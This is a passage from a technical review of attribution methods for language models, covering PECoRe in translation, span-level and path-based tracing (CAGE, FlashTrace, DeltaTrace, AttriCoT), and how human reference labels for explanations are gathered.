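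### Why scores fall when the method finds its own tokens

Sarti and colleagues tested the second step on both the tokens that annotators labeled (the gold tokens) and those that the KL divergence flagged.

On the gold tokens, most attribution methods found cues better than chance. They did better with model versions that used only the English context than with versions that also translated it. Sarti and colleagues connect this to earlier evidence that models use long contexts badly. A shorter context also leaves fewer wrong words to choose from, which may explain part of the difference.

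Scores were generally lower on the flagged tokens, especially for SCAT+ and the DiscEval-MT pronouns, and the best attention head's scores fell the most. An earlier version of the paper reports that this head had the highest scores on the gold tokens. Sarti and colleagues suggest that such heads learn to connect pronouns with nouns during training but do not transfer to other kinds of context use. Their choice of head probably contributed too, since they picked it for its agreement with the labels used in the test.

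In the final version, the two gradient methods were the most robust, but every method's results still varied a lot from one example to the next.

Mistakes in finding the tokens cause part of this fall. But the first step may also correctly flag a token like "vous" whose cues nobody has labeled.

Suppose a sentence has one labeled pronoun with two cues, and the attribution method finds exactly those two, for a cue F1 of 1. Now suppose the first step also flags "vous", and the method correctly links it to two earlier uses of "vous". If the evaluator pools all the selected cues, only two of the four match the labels, so precision falls to 0.5 and F1 to 0.67, even though every explanation is reasonable. To tell whether a low score comes from wrong cues or from reasonable ones that were never labeled, annotators would have to judge the pairs that PECoRe added.

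### Translations without labels

PECoRe can also run on unannotated text. Sarti and colleagues applied it to groups of three to five consecutive sentences from Flores-101, a translation benchmark, and raised both cut-offs to two standard deviations to keep only the clearest cases.

In one text, a mob of market women forces the king and Madam Elizabeth back to Paris. In the next sentence, "they" travel in a carriage. Without the context, OpusMT Large used "ils", which is correct for a man and a woman together. With the context, it used "elles". PECoRe flagged "elles" and linked it to the phrase about the market women, which suggests that the model had connected the pronoun with the wrong people.

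Whether this explanation counts as plausible depends on the instructions to annotators. Someone marking the evidence for the correct pronoun would choose the king and Madam Elizabeth, and the explanation would score zero. Someone asked why the model wrote "elles" instead of "ils" would probably choose the women. The second instruction is better for judging an explanation of a mistake, for the same reason that Ding and Koehn reversed their pass rule when the model was wrong. Replacing "women" with "men" and checking whether the pronoun changes would test the explanation directly, but the paper reports no such test.

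The match score "26-00", which became "26:00" when the context contained "10:00", is harder to interpret. The context-free translation was "26", so the contrast explains why the model added ":00" but not why neither translation kept "26-00". A context-free prediction is a convenient foil, but it may also be wrong.

Other errors began in the model's own earlier output. In a text about reindeer herding, mBART-50 translated "reindeer" as "renards", meaning foxes, in the first sentence. It wrote "renards" again in the next sentence, although it used the correct "rennes" when it translated that sentence alone. In a text about tennis, it translated "tie break" as "rupture de cravate", literally the breaking of a necktie, and PECoRe traced a second "cravate" to the first. Without the context, the model wrote "rupture de crayon", the breaking of a pencil. *From Insights to Impact* (Sarti, 2026),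 a summary of a doctoral thesis, lists occasional overreliance on the translated context among the main weaknesses that PECoRe exposed.

The context also sometimes helped. An English text used the abbreviation "CEP" for Haiti's electoral council. OpusMT Large expanded it to "Conseil Européen" without the context and to "Conseil électoral" with it. PECoRe linked "électoral" to the same word in the preceding translation.

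Sarti and colleagues chose these examples to illustrate what PECoRe can find. They did not count how often its pairs made sense to readers, so the examples do not show how plausible the model's use of context is overall.

### The cut-off depends on the other words

PECoRe's cut-off is relative to the rest of the sentence, so whether it flags a token depends partly on the other tokens. The software that Sarti and colleagues released includes two runs on the same short text about a stolen cow, which ends "Sadly, we could not foresee it would disappear." In the first run, a small OpusMT model translated "it" as "il". The KL divergence at "il" was 0.412 and the cut-off was 0.14, so PECoRe flagged it. But the model wrote the same sentence without the context, so the context had changed the probability of "il" without changing the model's choice of word.

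The explanation scored "cow" at 1.524 and "animal" at 1.472. A reader could accept "animal" as a reason for "il", since the French word is masculine, but the French word for "cow" is feminine, so "cow" should make "elle" more likely. A large gradient shows that a word has a strong effect but may not show which pronoun it makes more likely.

In the second run, an mBART-50 model without special training wrote "elle", which matches the feminine "vache" in its translation of the context, but PECoRe did not flag this word. The only token it flagged was a curly apostrophe, with a KL divergence of 3.505 against a cut-off of 1.08. The model had used curly apostrophes in the earlier sentences and continued to do so, but it used a straight one when it translated without the context. The choice of apostrophe does depend on the context, but few readers would want an explanation of it.

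One large shift like this can hide a smaller one. Suppose a ten-token sentence has a KL divergence of 3.5 at an apostrophe, 0.5 at "elle" and 0 everywhere else. The average is 0.40 and the standard deviation is 1.04, so the cut-off is 1.44 and "elle" is below it. If the apostrophe's score were 0 instead, the cut-off would be 0.20 and PECoRe would flag "elle", even though the pronoun's own score would still be 0.5.

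The rule also limits how many tokens PECoRe can flag. At most half of any set of numbers can be one standard deviation or more above the average, and at most a fifth can be two or more above it. If most of a text depends on the context, as in a document summary, the rule must miss much of that dependence. If the context is irrelevant, the rule will usually still flag the tokens with the largest random changes. A fixed cut-off would avoid both problems, but someone would have to choose it for each model and task, ideally using texts where the context is known to be irrelevant.

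### The context has to be removable

PECoRe requires an input that divides into a context and a part that still makes sense alone. Translation fits this well, because a model can translate a sentence without the ones before it. If the prompt is a single question, there may be nothing to remove. If the prompt asks for a summary of a document, removing the document leaves the model with nothing to summarise, so the context-free predictions are a poor basis for comparison.

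The division also determines which evidence PECoRe can find. In "A report about the Impressionists has won the writing competition", the evidence for "has" is in the same sentence, so removing an earlier sentence would not reveal it. One could treat the first five words as the context, but removing them would leave the model no preceding text from which to predict "has". PECoRe can therefore examine links to earlier text, but it cannot replace the agreement test within a sentence.

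Repeated information causes a similar problem. If the current sentence repeats a clue from the context, removing the context may hardly change the prediction, even if the model used both. A low score therefore shows only that the model could make nearly the same prediction without the context.

### Beyond translation

Translation also limits what a model can reasonably write. The source sentence determines most of the content, so removing the context should change only a few tokens, and these often have a clear alternative, such as "ils" for "elles". Sarti and colleagues chose translation partly because these limits make automatic evaluation easier and because labeled data existed.

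They also showed three examples from Zephyr, a chat model with 7 billion parameters. In one, the context describes a planet called Florbz and its inhabitants, the Squortz, who can say only "Qiz!" Asked for a short story about Florbz, the model wrote about one of the Squortz. Without the context, it wrote about a creature that was half flower and half bee. PECoRe linked "Squortz" and "Qiz!" in the story to the same words in the context. These links are plausible, but they are easy to see without an attribution method.

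In the second example, the context dates a fictional church to 1877, and the user asks how old it is. Zephyr answered that it was 143 years old, which Sarti and colleagues count as wrong. PECoRe linked the date in the answer to the date in the context, but linked "143" to an instruction to use only a few words. The instruction may explain why the answer starts with a bare number, but not the number itself. A reader would expect "1877" as the cue for "143", since calculating the age requires the date.

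The third example is more convincing. A customer wants to return an item after two months, and the refund policy in the context allows 30 days. PECoRe linked the word "unfortunately" in the model's refusal to the 30-day limit. Simple text matching would not find this link because it connects different words by meaning.

Sarti and colleagues did not compare any of these links with human labels, so the numerical evidence for PECoRe's plausibility comes only from English-French translation. MIRAGE later adapted the approach to link answers to retrieved documents.

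### Words that follow from the model's earlier words

Keeping the translation fixed makes the two runs comparable, but it also hides some effects of the context. In one of the unannotated texts, mBART-50 translated "goods" as the masculine "biens" with the context and as the feminine "marchandises" without it. PECoRe flagged "biens" and linked it to the same word in the preceding sentence. Later in the sentence, "taxed" also changed from the feminine "taxées" to the masculine "taxés", but PECoRe did not flag it.

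The reason is that "biens" comes before "taxés" in both runs, so the model still gives the masculine form a high probability without the context. If "taxés" has a probability of 0.95 with the context and 0.94 without it, for example, P-CXMI is only about 0.01. But if the model had generated its own translation without the context, it would have written "taxées".

Sarti and colleagues note that "taxés" does not depend directly on the context, which is correct under their definition. But the context affected it indirectly, through the choice of "biens". In the sentence about Madam Elizabeth, the context likewise affected "retournées" and "entourées" indirectly, because their feminine endings follow from "elles".

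Such effects may cover only a few word endings in a translated sentence, but they can cover much more in a longer text. Once Zephyr has written "Squortz", it can repeat the name without the context, so a second use may get a low score even though the name came from the prompt. As the output gets longer, more of the original evidence is available in the text the model has already written, so a comparison with a fixed text can show less about where that evidence came from.

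## Explaining a whole span and tracing influence through the model's own text

Many current models write hundreds or thousands of tokens of reasoning before they answer, so most of the text just before the answer is their own. An explanation may then attribute the answer mainly to this reasoning and little to the prompt. To evaluate such explanations, evaluators have to decide which span of output to explain and how to trace its evidence back through the rest of the output.

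### One score for many tokens

The target span is the stretch of generated text that an explanation is about. It can be the final answer, one step of the reasoning or the whole response. Liang and colleagues, who developed the method DeltaTrace, give a span a single score by adding up the log-probabilities of its tokens:

$$F(x;y) = \sum_{t \in \mathcal{T}} \log p(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y$ is the stored response and $\mathcal{T}$ contains the span's token positions. The response stays fixed, so when a researcher changes the prompt, the model only recomputes the probability of the same tokens. An attribution method can then treat $F$ as one output and give each prompt token one score for the whole span.

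The total does not show which parts of the span contributed to it. Suppose a model answers the question "Ben has 3 bags with 4 apples in each. How many apples does he have?" and a researcher masks the question and gets these made-up results.

| Part of the response | Tokens | Log-probability with question | Without question | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ben has 3 bags of 4 apples | 7 | −1.0 | −29.0 | 28 |
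| so he has | 3 | −0.5 | −1.5 | 1 |
| 12 | 1 | −0.1 | −1.1 | 1 |

The part that repeats the question accounts for 28 of the total change of 30, because the question is easy to copy when it is there and very hard to reproduce when it is missing. The answer hardly changes because the numbers needed to calculate it are still in the fixed text. An explanation of the whole response would therefore mostly explain the copying.

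Dividing the total by the number of tokens makes spans of different lengths comparable, and *Tracing the Evidence* uses such an average to test its explanations. But averaging divides every contribution within a span by the same number, so the copied part still accounts for 28/30 of the change.

Opposite effects can also cancel. Suppose a model writes, "The meeting may be on Tuesday. No, the email says Wednesday." The word "Wednesday" in the prompt might lower the log-probability of the first sentence by 2 and raise that of the second by 2. The word's score for the whole span would be zero, although it affected both sentences. One remedy is to report size and direction separately. *Segment-Level Attribution for Selective Learning of Long Reasoning Traces* does this by measuring attribution strength and direction consistency for each segment of reasoning.

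A shorter span avoids some of this mixing but may leave out evidence. Pan and colleagues explained only the last token of each response on HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from different paragraphs, and recovered 16.1% of the labeled evidence. They recovered 38.4% when they explained the whole response after the reasoning.

### Direct and indirect influence

Suppose a prompt contains two important words, A and B, and the model writes one reasoning token before its answer. An attribution method returns the following shares, which are invented for this example.

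| Token explained | Share from A | Share from B | Share from reasoning token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning token | 0.9 | 0.1 | – |
| Answer | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.8 |

The direct scores for the answer put A and B level at 0.1. But most of the answer's attribution goes to the reasoning token, and most of that token's attribution goes to A. To include this indirect influence, one multiplies the shares along each path from a prompt word to the answer and adds up the paths:

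$$\text{A: } 0.1 + 0.8 \times 0.9 = 0.82 \qquad\qquad \text{B: } 0.1 + 0.8 \times 0.1 = 0.18$$

A's score is now more than four times B's. If annotators had marked only A, the direct scores would have made a reasonable explanation look no better than chance.

In a long response, influence can pass through many tokens, so following only the strongest path may miss most of it. *Tracing the Evidence* gives an example from a model that answers questions about pictures. The evidence was an image patch showing an officer's cap, and the reasoning mentioned "wearing" and "badge". The patch ranked 164th out of 176 by direct score, 51st by the strongest path, and 2nd by the sum of all paths.

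The method also lets a researcher give longer paths less weight. If each step multiplies a path's weight by 0.5, and we ignore the method's other rescaling, A would score 0.5 × 0.1 + 0.25 × 0.72 = 0.23 and B would score 0.07. A's share of the total falls from 82% to 77%. The researcher chooses how much indirect evidence should count, so two researchers can get different explanations from the same direct scores.

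### When multiplying along paths is justified

Multiplying influences is exact if every influence is linear. If the reasoning token's value is 0.9A + 0.1B, and the answer's value is 0.1A + 0.1B plus 0.8 times the reasoning token's value, then substitution gives 0.82A + 0.18B for the answer. Language models are not linear, and *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* describes its use of this rule as a structured abstraction, not a direct reading of the model's internal computation.

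Multiplying attributions along paths can give wrong results because a later token may use only part of the information in an earlier one. In the example about Ben, suppose the reasoning sentence gets half its attribution from "3" and half from "4". If the next question is how many bags Ben has, the answer depends only on the part of the sentence that came from "3", but multiplying would still assign half of the sentence's influence to "4". Using single tokens instead of sentences reduces this problem, but a token's internal representation also contains several kinds of information.

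Another complication is that the model writes discrete tokens. If it always picks the most probable token, and removing A lowers the reasoning token's probability from 0.99 to 0.70, it still writes that token, and the later text changes only through A's other effects. If removing A makes another token the most probable, everything after it may change. A share of 0.9 does not distinguish these cases.

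An early token can affect later text directly, as well as through the tokens in between. *Beyond the Opening* (2026) studied how the first token of a model's reasoning affects the length of the rest. The study replaced the first token with one typical of longer reasoning and kept the other tokens of the opening fixed, and the remaining reasoning became significantly longer. A trace therefore has to keep the direct link from a token to distant text as well as the paths through intermediate tokens.

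Holding the response fixed also hides some indirect influence, as it did when PECoRe missed "taxés". If a researcher masks A, the reasoning token stays in place and can still affect the answer. Including the reasoning in the target span adds A's effect on the reasoning token to the total, but it does so whether or not the answer depended on that token. A prompt word that led to an irrelevant remark would therefore also get credit.

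### Two kinds of test

Studies of these methods use two kinds of test, which measure different things. One kind, the recovery test, checks how much of the evidence that researchers planted or labeled in the prompt is among the highest-scoring tokens. This resembles a plausibility test, but the labels often come from how the task was built and may differ from what people would mark.

For example, the benchmark RULER includes needle-in-a-haystack tasks, which hide sentences such as "The special magic number for X is Y" in essays and require the model to report the numbers. The inserted sentences are the reference evidence. Pan and colleagues define the recovery rate as the share of evidence tokens in the top 10% of input tokens by score. They include only correct answers because recovery is meaningful only if the model used the evidence. A correct answer strongly suggests that it did when the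 number is random, but a model may answer a HotpotQA question using facts it learned in training.

Deletion tests measure faithfulness and need no labels. They mask prompt tokens in order of their scores, starting with the highest, and record how the probability of the fixed response falls. RISE is the average fraction of the original probability that remains. If four deletions leave 0.3, 0.2, 0.1 and 0, RISE is 0.15. If they leave 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0, it is 0.60. A lower value is better because it means the probability fell sooner. A second metric, MAS, adds a penalty when the sizes of the scores do not match the sizes of the drops. Deletion tests have their own flaws, but they at least measure the model's behavior rather than readers' judgments.

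### Attribution graphs

*Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* introduces CAGE, which applies the path rule to any attribution method that can score a single prediction. CAGE first explains every generated token using all earlier tokens. It sets negative scores to zero and divides the rest by their sum, so that the scores for each generated token add up to one. These scores form a matrix $M$, with one row for each token explained, and the total influence is

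$$M + M^2 + M^3 + \dots = M(I - M)^{-1}$$

$M$ holds the direct influences, $M^2$ holds the influences along two-step paths, and so on. The sum ends because influence only runs from earlier tokens to later ones. The right-hand side, where $I$ is the identity matrix, gives the same result in one calculation. For each generated token, the influences from the prompt add up to exactly one, as 0.82 and 0.18 do in the example.

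Without these restrictions, the results can become unstable. If a prompt word lowers the probability of a reasoning token that itself lowers the probability of the answer, multiplying the two negative scores gives a positive one. Over long paths, the sign can flip repeatedly, and scores above one can grow at every step. But setting negative scores to zero removes evidence against a token, such as "Wednesday" in the example about the meeting. Forcing every row to add up to one makes even a token that depends on nothing in particular pass on a full share of influence.

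The paper tested versions of CAGE without its restrictions, using MoreHopQA, a dataset whose questions extend a chain of facts with a further step such as arithmetic. With erasure scores on Qwen3-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters, RISE (lower is better) was 0.241 for direct scores alone and 0.186 for CAGE. It was 0.212 without the rule that rows add up to one, and 0.214 when negative scores were kept as well. But with a method that combines attention and gradients, CAGE did slightly better without that rule (0.346) than with it (0.351), so the case for normalising depends on the attribution method.

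CAGE's recovery test used arithmetic word problems with inserted sentences that read "Unrelated sentence." Its measure, attribution coverage, is the share of original sentences that receive between half and one and a half times an equal share of the attribution. In a problem with four original sentences, a sentence counts if it receives between 0.125 and 0.375. CAGE improved coverage in 17 of 20 combinations of model and attribution method. With erasure scores on a Llama model with 3 billion parameters, coverage rose from 0.237 to 0.420.

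The measure assumes that all the original sentences are about equally important. If the scores were 0.4, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.2, coverage would be 0.75, even if the first sentence was more important than the others. A person marking evidence might also leave out an original sentence that only gives background.

In deletion tests, CAGE did better than direct scores in all 120 comparisons across three datasets and four models, although some differences were as small as 0.001. This consistency is good evidence that direct scores leave out something the model uses. It does not show that each path is correct, because the tests use only the final scores of the prompt sentences.

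### Tracing back in a few passes

CAGE has to explain every generated token, so longer responses take more computation. To reduce this, CAGE's tests use whole sentences as units. FlashTrace, a method by Pan and colleagues, instead explains a whole span of tokens in one pass.

Pan and colleagues illustrated the need for such a method in a small pilot study, where they gave Qwen3-8B one RULER task that required tracing a value through a chain of variables. As the model's reasoning got longer, the share of attribution going to it rose from about 80% to over 90%. The recovery rate was 26% when the model answered directly and fell below 10% when it reasoned first. This is only one example, but it fits the general problem that a method that correctly finds the last step of a calculation will score badly against labels in the prompt.

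FlashTrace adds up the model's internal vectors for all tokens in the target span. It then measures how much this total $Y$ would shrink without the part $Z$ that comes from a given earlier token:

$$\text{score} = \max\big(0,\ \lVert Y \rVert_1 - \lVert Y - Z \rVert_1\big)$$

The sum takes little computation because, in each attention head, an earlier token sends the same vector to every later position, scaled by a different attention weight. FlashTrace can therefore add the weights first and multiply once. But vectors from different positions can partly cancel in the total, as the log-probabilities did in the example about the meeting. The score also measures where information came from, not how much the probability would fall without it.

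The method first explains the answer. If part of the attribution goes to the reasoning, a second pass takes the reasoning as its target and weights each reasoning token by its score from the first pass. The final score of a prompt token is

$$w = w^{(0)} + \rho_0\, w^{(1)}$$

Here $w^{(0)}$ and $w^{(1)}$ are its scores in the two passes, and $\rho_0$ is the share that the first pass assigned to the reasoning. With one reasoning token and $\rho_0 = 0.8$, this is the same calculation as before and gives 0.82 and 0.18. With many reasoning tokens, the second pass may assign some of its attribution to earlier reasoning, and that part is lost unless the researcher adds more passes.

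How much does tracing back help? On MoreHopQA, the deletion scores hardly depend on it.

| Extra passes through the reasoning | RISE | MAS |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.127 | 0.209 |
| 1 | 0.128 | 0.205 |
| 2 | 0.130 | 0.206 |
| 3 | 0.133 | 0.209 |

These figures do not support Pan and colleagues' claim that one extra pass significantly improves faithfulness. With the extra pass, RISE is slightly worse and MAS is slightly better, possibly because both metrics use only the scores of prompt tokens. Even if direct attribution gives the prompt only a small share, it may rank the prompt tokens in nearly the right order.

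A separate comparison suggests that the shortcut of summing vectors loses little. Tracing every reasoning token individually gave a RISE of 0.116, compared with 0.128 for FlashTrace, but took 11.2 seconds instead of 0.72.

Pan and colleagues also report where FlashTrace works badly. When many tokens each contribute a little evidence, the method spreads its scores thinly and may leave important tokens out of the top ranks. Formatting and connecting words sometimes get more attribution than their meaning justifies. In such cases, they advise treating the results as a rough indication of where the evidence is.

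### Effects of one step on another

For some questions, the path back to the prompt matters less than how the steps depend on each other. Wei, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026), in *Local Causal Attribution of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, divide the prompt and the response into units, such as sentences, and explain each unit of the response by the units before it. Their method, AttriCoT, removes units, records the average log-probability per token of each later unit, and fits a linear model:

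$$\text{average log-probability of unit } t = \gamma_t + \sum_{s} \alpha_{s,t} + \sum_{\tau < t} \beta_{\tau,t}$$

The sums include only units that are still present. The coefficient $\alpha_{s,t}$ is the influence of prompt unit $s$, $\beta_{\tau,t}$ is the influence of an earlier response unit $\tau$, and $\gamma_t$ is a constant. By default, AttriCoT removes one unit at a time. Without a penalty on large coefficients, each fitted coefficient equals the drop caused by removing its unit, so this version is the erasure method applied to sentences.

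Running the model once after each removal measures the effects on all later units, so the number of runs grows only linearly with the number of units. As with PECoRe, repeated evidence is a problem because two steps that state the same intermediate result can both get low scores. Wei and colleagues also tried removing pairs of units, which doubled the computation and gave only a small improvement.

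The AttriCoT paper calls its approach local because it explains one particular response. Other methods remove or change a step, let the model write new text from there and measure how often the answer changes. These methods include influence through changed text, which AttriCoT leaves out, but they take far more compute. They also measure effects across the responses a model might give, whereas a reader usually wants to understand the response on the screen.

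To evaluate each method, Wei and colleagues removed up to 20% of the earlier units, starting with the highest-ranked, and measured how much the log-probability of the explained unit fell. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, AttriCoT's summary score for one model was 231, compared with 196 for the closest competing method (higher is better). AttriCoT was best in nearly all comparisons over five datasets and four models. AttriCoT had an advantage, though, because the test measures the same kind of drop that it uses to assign scores.

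The scores also show that the prompt's direct influence, relative to that of earlier steps, was high at the start of the response and then fell. It rose again and peaked between about half and four fifths of the way through. Wei and colleagues suggest that the models go back to the question to check an answer they have reached, but have not tested this.

### Contributions that add up to a measured change

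AttriCoT measures a real change for each unit but removes one at a time. DeltaTrace starts from one large change and divides it among the prompt tokens. Liang and colleagues run the model once on the original prompt and once with all the tokens they want to explain replaced by a marker for the end of a text. The response is the same in both runs. The difference between the two span scores is the total to explain:

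$$\Delta F = F(x_{\text{original}}; y) - F(x_{\text{masked}}; y) = \sum_i A_i$$

$A_i$ is the contribution of token $i$. It is positive if the token supports the response and negative if the token counts against it. The contributions must add up to $\Delta F$.

An ordinary gradient does not guarantee this because it describes only very small changes. Suppose a calculation squares its input, and masking changes that input from 3 to 0. The output falls by 9, but the gradient at 3 is 6, which would predict a fall of 6 × 3 = 18. DeltaTrace instead uses the slope of the line between the two points, 9/3 = 3, and gets 3 × 3 = 9. It works backwards through the model, replacing each gradient with such a slope.

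When two inputs to an operation change together, DeltaTrace has to divide their joint effect between them. Suppose the operation multiplies two numbers, which are 3 and 5 in the original run and 1 and 2 in the masked one. The product falls by 13, from 15 to 2. DeltaTrace multiplies each number's change by the average of the other number's two values. The first number gets 2 × 3.5 = 7 and the second gets 3 × 2 = 6, which add up to 13.

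Because the contributions add up, their sum over a sentence or passage is also meaningful. Masking everything at once also helps with repeated evidence, because if a fact appears twice, the total change includes the loss of both copies. But the rule allows many ways to divide the total. In the multiplication, giving 10 to the first number and 3 to the second would also add up to 13. Splitting the joint effect equally is a reasonable convention. Replacing the tokens with something other than the end-of-text marker would change the total.

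### Recovery and deletion on the same examples

Liang and colleagues compared DeltaTrace with FlashTrace and five other methods on 1,243 examples that Pan and colleagues had released, using responses from Qwen3-8B. The examples included 100 from each of ten RULER tasks, 100 competition mathematics problems, 95 questions from MoreHopQA and 48 from HotpotQA. The table shows the six needle-in-a-haystack tasks. The model must find the values of several keys in the first three tasks and several values of one key in the other three.

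| Task | Recovered by FlashTrace | Recovered by DeltaTrace | RISE, FlashTrace | RISE, DeltaTrace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 keys | 46.32% | 67.24% | 0.068 | 0.072 |
| 4 keys | 39.58% | 47.16% | 0.113 | 0.145 |
| 8 keys | 7.72% | 13.59% | 0.352 | 0.429 |
| 2 values | 53.46% | 77.79% | 0.069 | 0.060 |
| 4 values | 49.37% | 56.79% | 0.070 | 0.059 |
| 8 values | 19.52% | 25.19% | 0.183 | 0.116 |

DeltaTrace recovered more of the evidence than FlashTrace in every task, by 5.67 to 24.33 percentage points. For both methods, recovery fell as the number of hidden facts rose. Picking 10% of the tokens at random would recover 10% of the evidence on average, so with eight keys, FlashTrace did worse than chance and DeltaTrace only slightly better. The 10% limit makes these tasks harder because even a perfect ranking could recover only half of the hidden sentences if they took up 20% of the prompt.

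On the tasks with several keys, DeltaTrace recovered more of the planted sentences, but deleting FlashTrace's top tokens lowered the probability of the response faster. With eight keys, FlashTrace also had the better MAS, at 0.427 against 0.605. The recovery label covers a whole inserted sentence, including words such as "special magic number" that are the same for every key, while the response may depend only on the key and its value. A method can therefore improve its recovery score by giving high ranks to words that hardly affect the response. The settings also differed, as FlashTrace made three extra passes for recovery and one for deletion.

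DeltaTrace had the best RISE on 10 of the 13 tasks and the best MAS on 11. Its RISE was 0.232 against FlashTrace's 0.349 on the mathematics problems, and 0.070 against 0.128 on MoreHopQA. The deletion test masks tokens with the same end-of-text marker that DeltaTrace uses to compute its scores, which may have improved its results.

On HotpotQA, Liang and colleagues counted an example as a success only if the selected sentences, up to 30% of the text, included every supporting fact. AttnLRP, a variant of relevance propagation, succeeded in 87.5% of cases, DeltaTrace in 85.4% and FlashTrace in 75.0%. AttnLRP succeeded on only one more of the 48 questions than DeltaTrace. On a second model, Qwen3.5-9B, DeltaTrace succeeded in 95.8% and FlashTrace in 58.3%.

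Recovery results can also depend on which tokens are ranked. In one of RULER's variable-tracking tasks, the evidence consists of the assignments that pass a value from one variable to the next. Pan and colleagues selected the top 10% of tokens from the whole input, while Liang and colleagues selected the top 10% from only the body of the passage. The table includes IFR, the method that FlashTrace extends to whole spans.

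| Method | Whole input ranked | Only the passage ranked |
|---|---|---|
| FlashTrace | 69.8% | 72.4% |
| AttnLRP | 21.2% | 83.4% |
| IFR | 13.6% | 81.2% |
| DeltaTrace | – | 93.8% |

FlashTrace leads by a wide margin in the first column but trails in the second. The two studies differ in other details, such as the number of FlashTrace's passes, but AttnLRP and IFR probably did badly in the first column because they gave high scores to tokens outside the passage, such as those in the question. That is a mistake only if the labels should exclude such tokens. The question does influence the answer, and a person asked to mark everything relevant might well mark the question too.

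### What should people mark?

A question from MoreHopQA illustrates the choice. The model has to identify the director of a 2004 film in which Kam Heskin plays Paige Morgan, then count the letters in the director's first name, leaving out the first and last. According to the accompanying text, Heskin played this role in *The Prince and Me*, and Martha Coolidge directed the film. The answer is 4, for the letters "arth" in "Martha".

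If annotators can mark only the prompt, they would probably choose the sentences about the role and the director, along with the question. This set is a fair reference for scores that include indirect influence but a poor one for direct scores, because the model may have written "Martha" in its reasoning just before counting the letters. A method that highlights that word explains "4" well but would get no credit.

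Alternatively, annotators could mark the immediate evidence for each step. They might link "4" to the spelled-out name, the name to the director, and the director to the film. These labels fit direct scores and can reveal errors that can't be detected with prompt labels, such as an explanation that finds the right sentences but connects them to the wrong steps. They take more work and apply to only one response, since another may reach the same answer by a different route. Neither Pan and colleagues nor Liang and colleagues report a recovery score for MoreHopQA, although the dataset marks the supporting paragraphs for every step of each question.

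Annotators need a precise question for such links. *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts* (2025) provides a possible format. Participants see a question and a model's reasoning, with one step marked as the target and four earlier steps as candidates. They are told what the target would change to and choose the candidate whose removal would cause that change. The stated change works like a foil because it gives every participant the same alternative. The study tests the readers, since the model's behaviour determines which choice is correct. A plausibility test would instead use the readers' choices as the reference and score the attribution method against them.

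Combining links into prompt labels can mislead, because annotators usually mark evidence only as relevant or not. In the example with words A and B, they might link the answer to the reasoning token and the reasoning token to both words. Following the links back would then mark A and B equally, although their total scores are 0.82 and 0.18. In a long response, this may link nearly every word of the prompt to the answer. It is safer to collect prompt labels directly and use the links to check the intermediate steps.

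The instructions also determine how much indirect evidence belongs in the rationale. In one of CAGE's tests, a model had to list three of five facts and chose the second, third and fifth. When CAGE was used to explain the last two facts listed, it also gave weight to the prompt sentence containing the first fact listed. The paper interprets this as the model keeping track of used facts to avoid repeating them, although the first fact may also have influenced the later ones in another way, such as through the list's format. Someone asked to mark where the last two facts came from would leave that sentence out, while someone asked why the model listed those two instead of repeating the first would include it.

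## Where the reference evidence for longer outputs comes from

In an agreement test, a grammar rule supplies the labels. No such rule covers a word in a summary or a sentence in an answer, so researchers have had to get labels for longer outputs in other ways. Their procedures differ in what they ask annotators, what unit the annotators mark, and what a label is evidence for.

| Procedure | Question | Unit | What a label is evidence for |
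|---|---|---|---|
| Guessing game | Which words let someone else guess the next one? | Word | The words are enough for a reader |
| Word alignment | Which source words does this word translate? | Word | The words have the same meaning |
| Citation check | Does this document support the answer? | Document | The answer has backing |
| Comprehension marking | Which words does one need to answer the question? | Word | The answer is at this place in the text |
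| Preference study | Which highlighting explains the output better? | Whole explanation | Readers find it convincing |
| Planted text | None, because the researcher inserted the text | Sentence or passage | The text does or does not contain the answer |

Only the preference study asks about the model at all, and its participants cannot observe how the model produced the output.

### Words that let another person guess

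Vafa and colleagues wanted human and model rationales to answer the same question, so they started from a definition that applies to both. The best rationale for a token $y_t$ is the smallest set $S$ of earlier tokens from which the model would still predict it:

$$\text{minimize } |S| \quad \text{subject to} \quad \arg\max_{v}\, p(v \mid y_S) = y_t$$

Trying every possible set of context tokens takes far too long. Greedy rationalization starts with the token just before the prediction and tries adding each of the other context tokens. It keeps the one that makes $y_t$ most probable, and repeats this until $y_t$ is the model's top prediction. In one step of the paper's example, the rationale for "bark" contains only "dogs". Adding "loud" gives "bark" a probability of 0.41, while adding "hungry" gives 0.13, so the method keeps "loud".

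GPT-2 handles text with gaps badly, so the researchers first fine-tuned it on text with randomly missing words. This did not harm its predictions on complete text, but the explanations describe the fine-tuned model, not the original.

The human rationales come from Lambada, a collection of story passages whose last word people can guess reliably only if they have read the whole passage. Passages in which the last word also appeared earlier were left out. One volunteer, the selector, ranked 15 words from the passage by how much they would help someone guess the last word. A second volunteer, the predictor, saw these words one at a time and guessed after each. The words shown by the time the predictor first guessed the right word, or a synonym, became the human rationale. For a passage ending in "contract", the rationale included "services" and "required".

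This procedure gives "evidence" a concrete meaning, which few other label sets do. But the rationale depends on the individual predictor and selector. A predictor who guesses quickly produces a short rationale. If the selector ranks a decisive word tenth, the nine words above it may also end up in the rationale.

The researchers collected 107 rationales averaging six words. For each attribution method, they then added tokens in order of score until the set was sufficient for GPT-2.

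| Method | Tokens selected | Intersection-over-union | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy rationalization | 17.9 | 0.25 | 0.35 |
| Attention, average of all layers | 48.7 | 0.20 | 0.28 |
| Attention, last layer | 54.6 | 0.15 | 0.25 |
| Gradient norm | 60.2 | 0.14 | 0.22 |
| Gradient × input | 68.3 | 0.12 | 0.21 |

Much of the difference comes from length. A rationale of 50 tokens that contains all six human words has an F1 of only 2 × 6 / (50 + 6) = 0.21. After the first five tokens, averaged attention agreed with people better than greedy rationalization, but it lost this lead because it had to keep adding tokens. The results are good evidence that the greedy method finds compact sets that are sufficient for the model, but weaker evidence that it finds the words people would name first.

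The word to explain is the story's last word, which GPT-2 might not have generated. If GPT-2 gives another word a higher probability even with the full passage, no set of tokens is sufficient, and the search can end only by selecting the whole passage.

### A label for nearly every translated word

The same paper contains an early test that covers almost a whole output. For 500 German-English sentence pairs, people had marked which German words each English word translates. Vafa and colleagues compared these alignments with a translation model's rationale for each word in the English reference translations.

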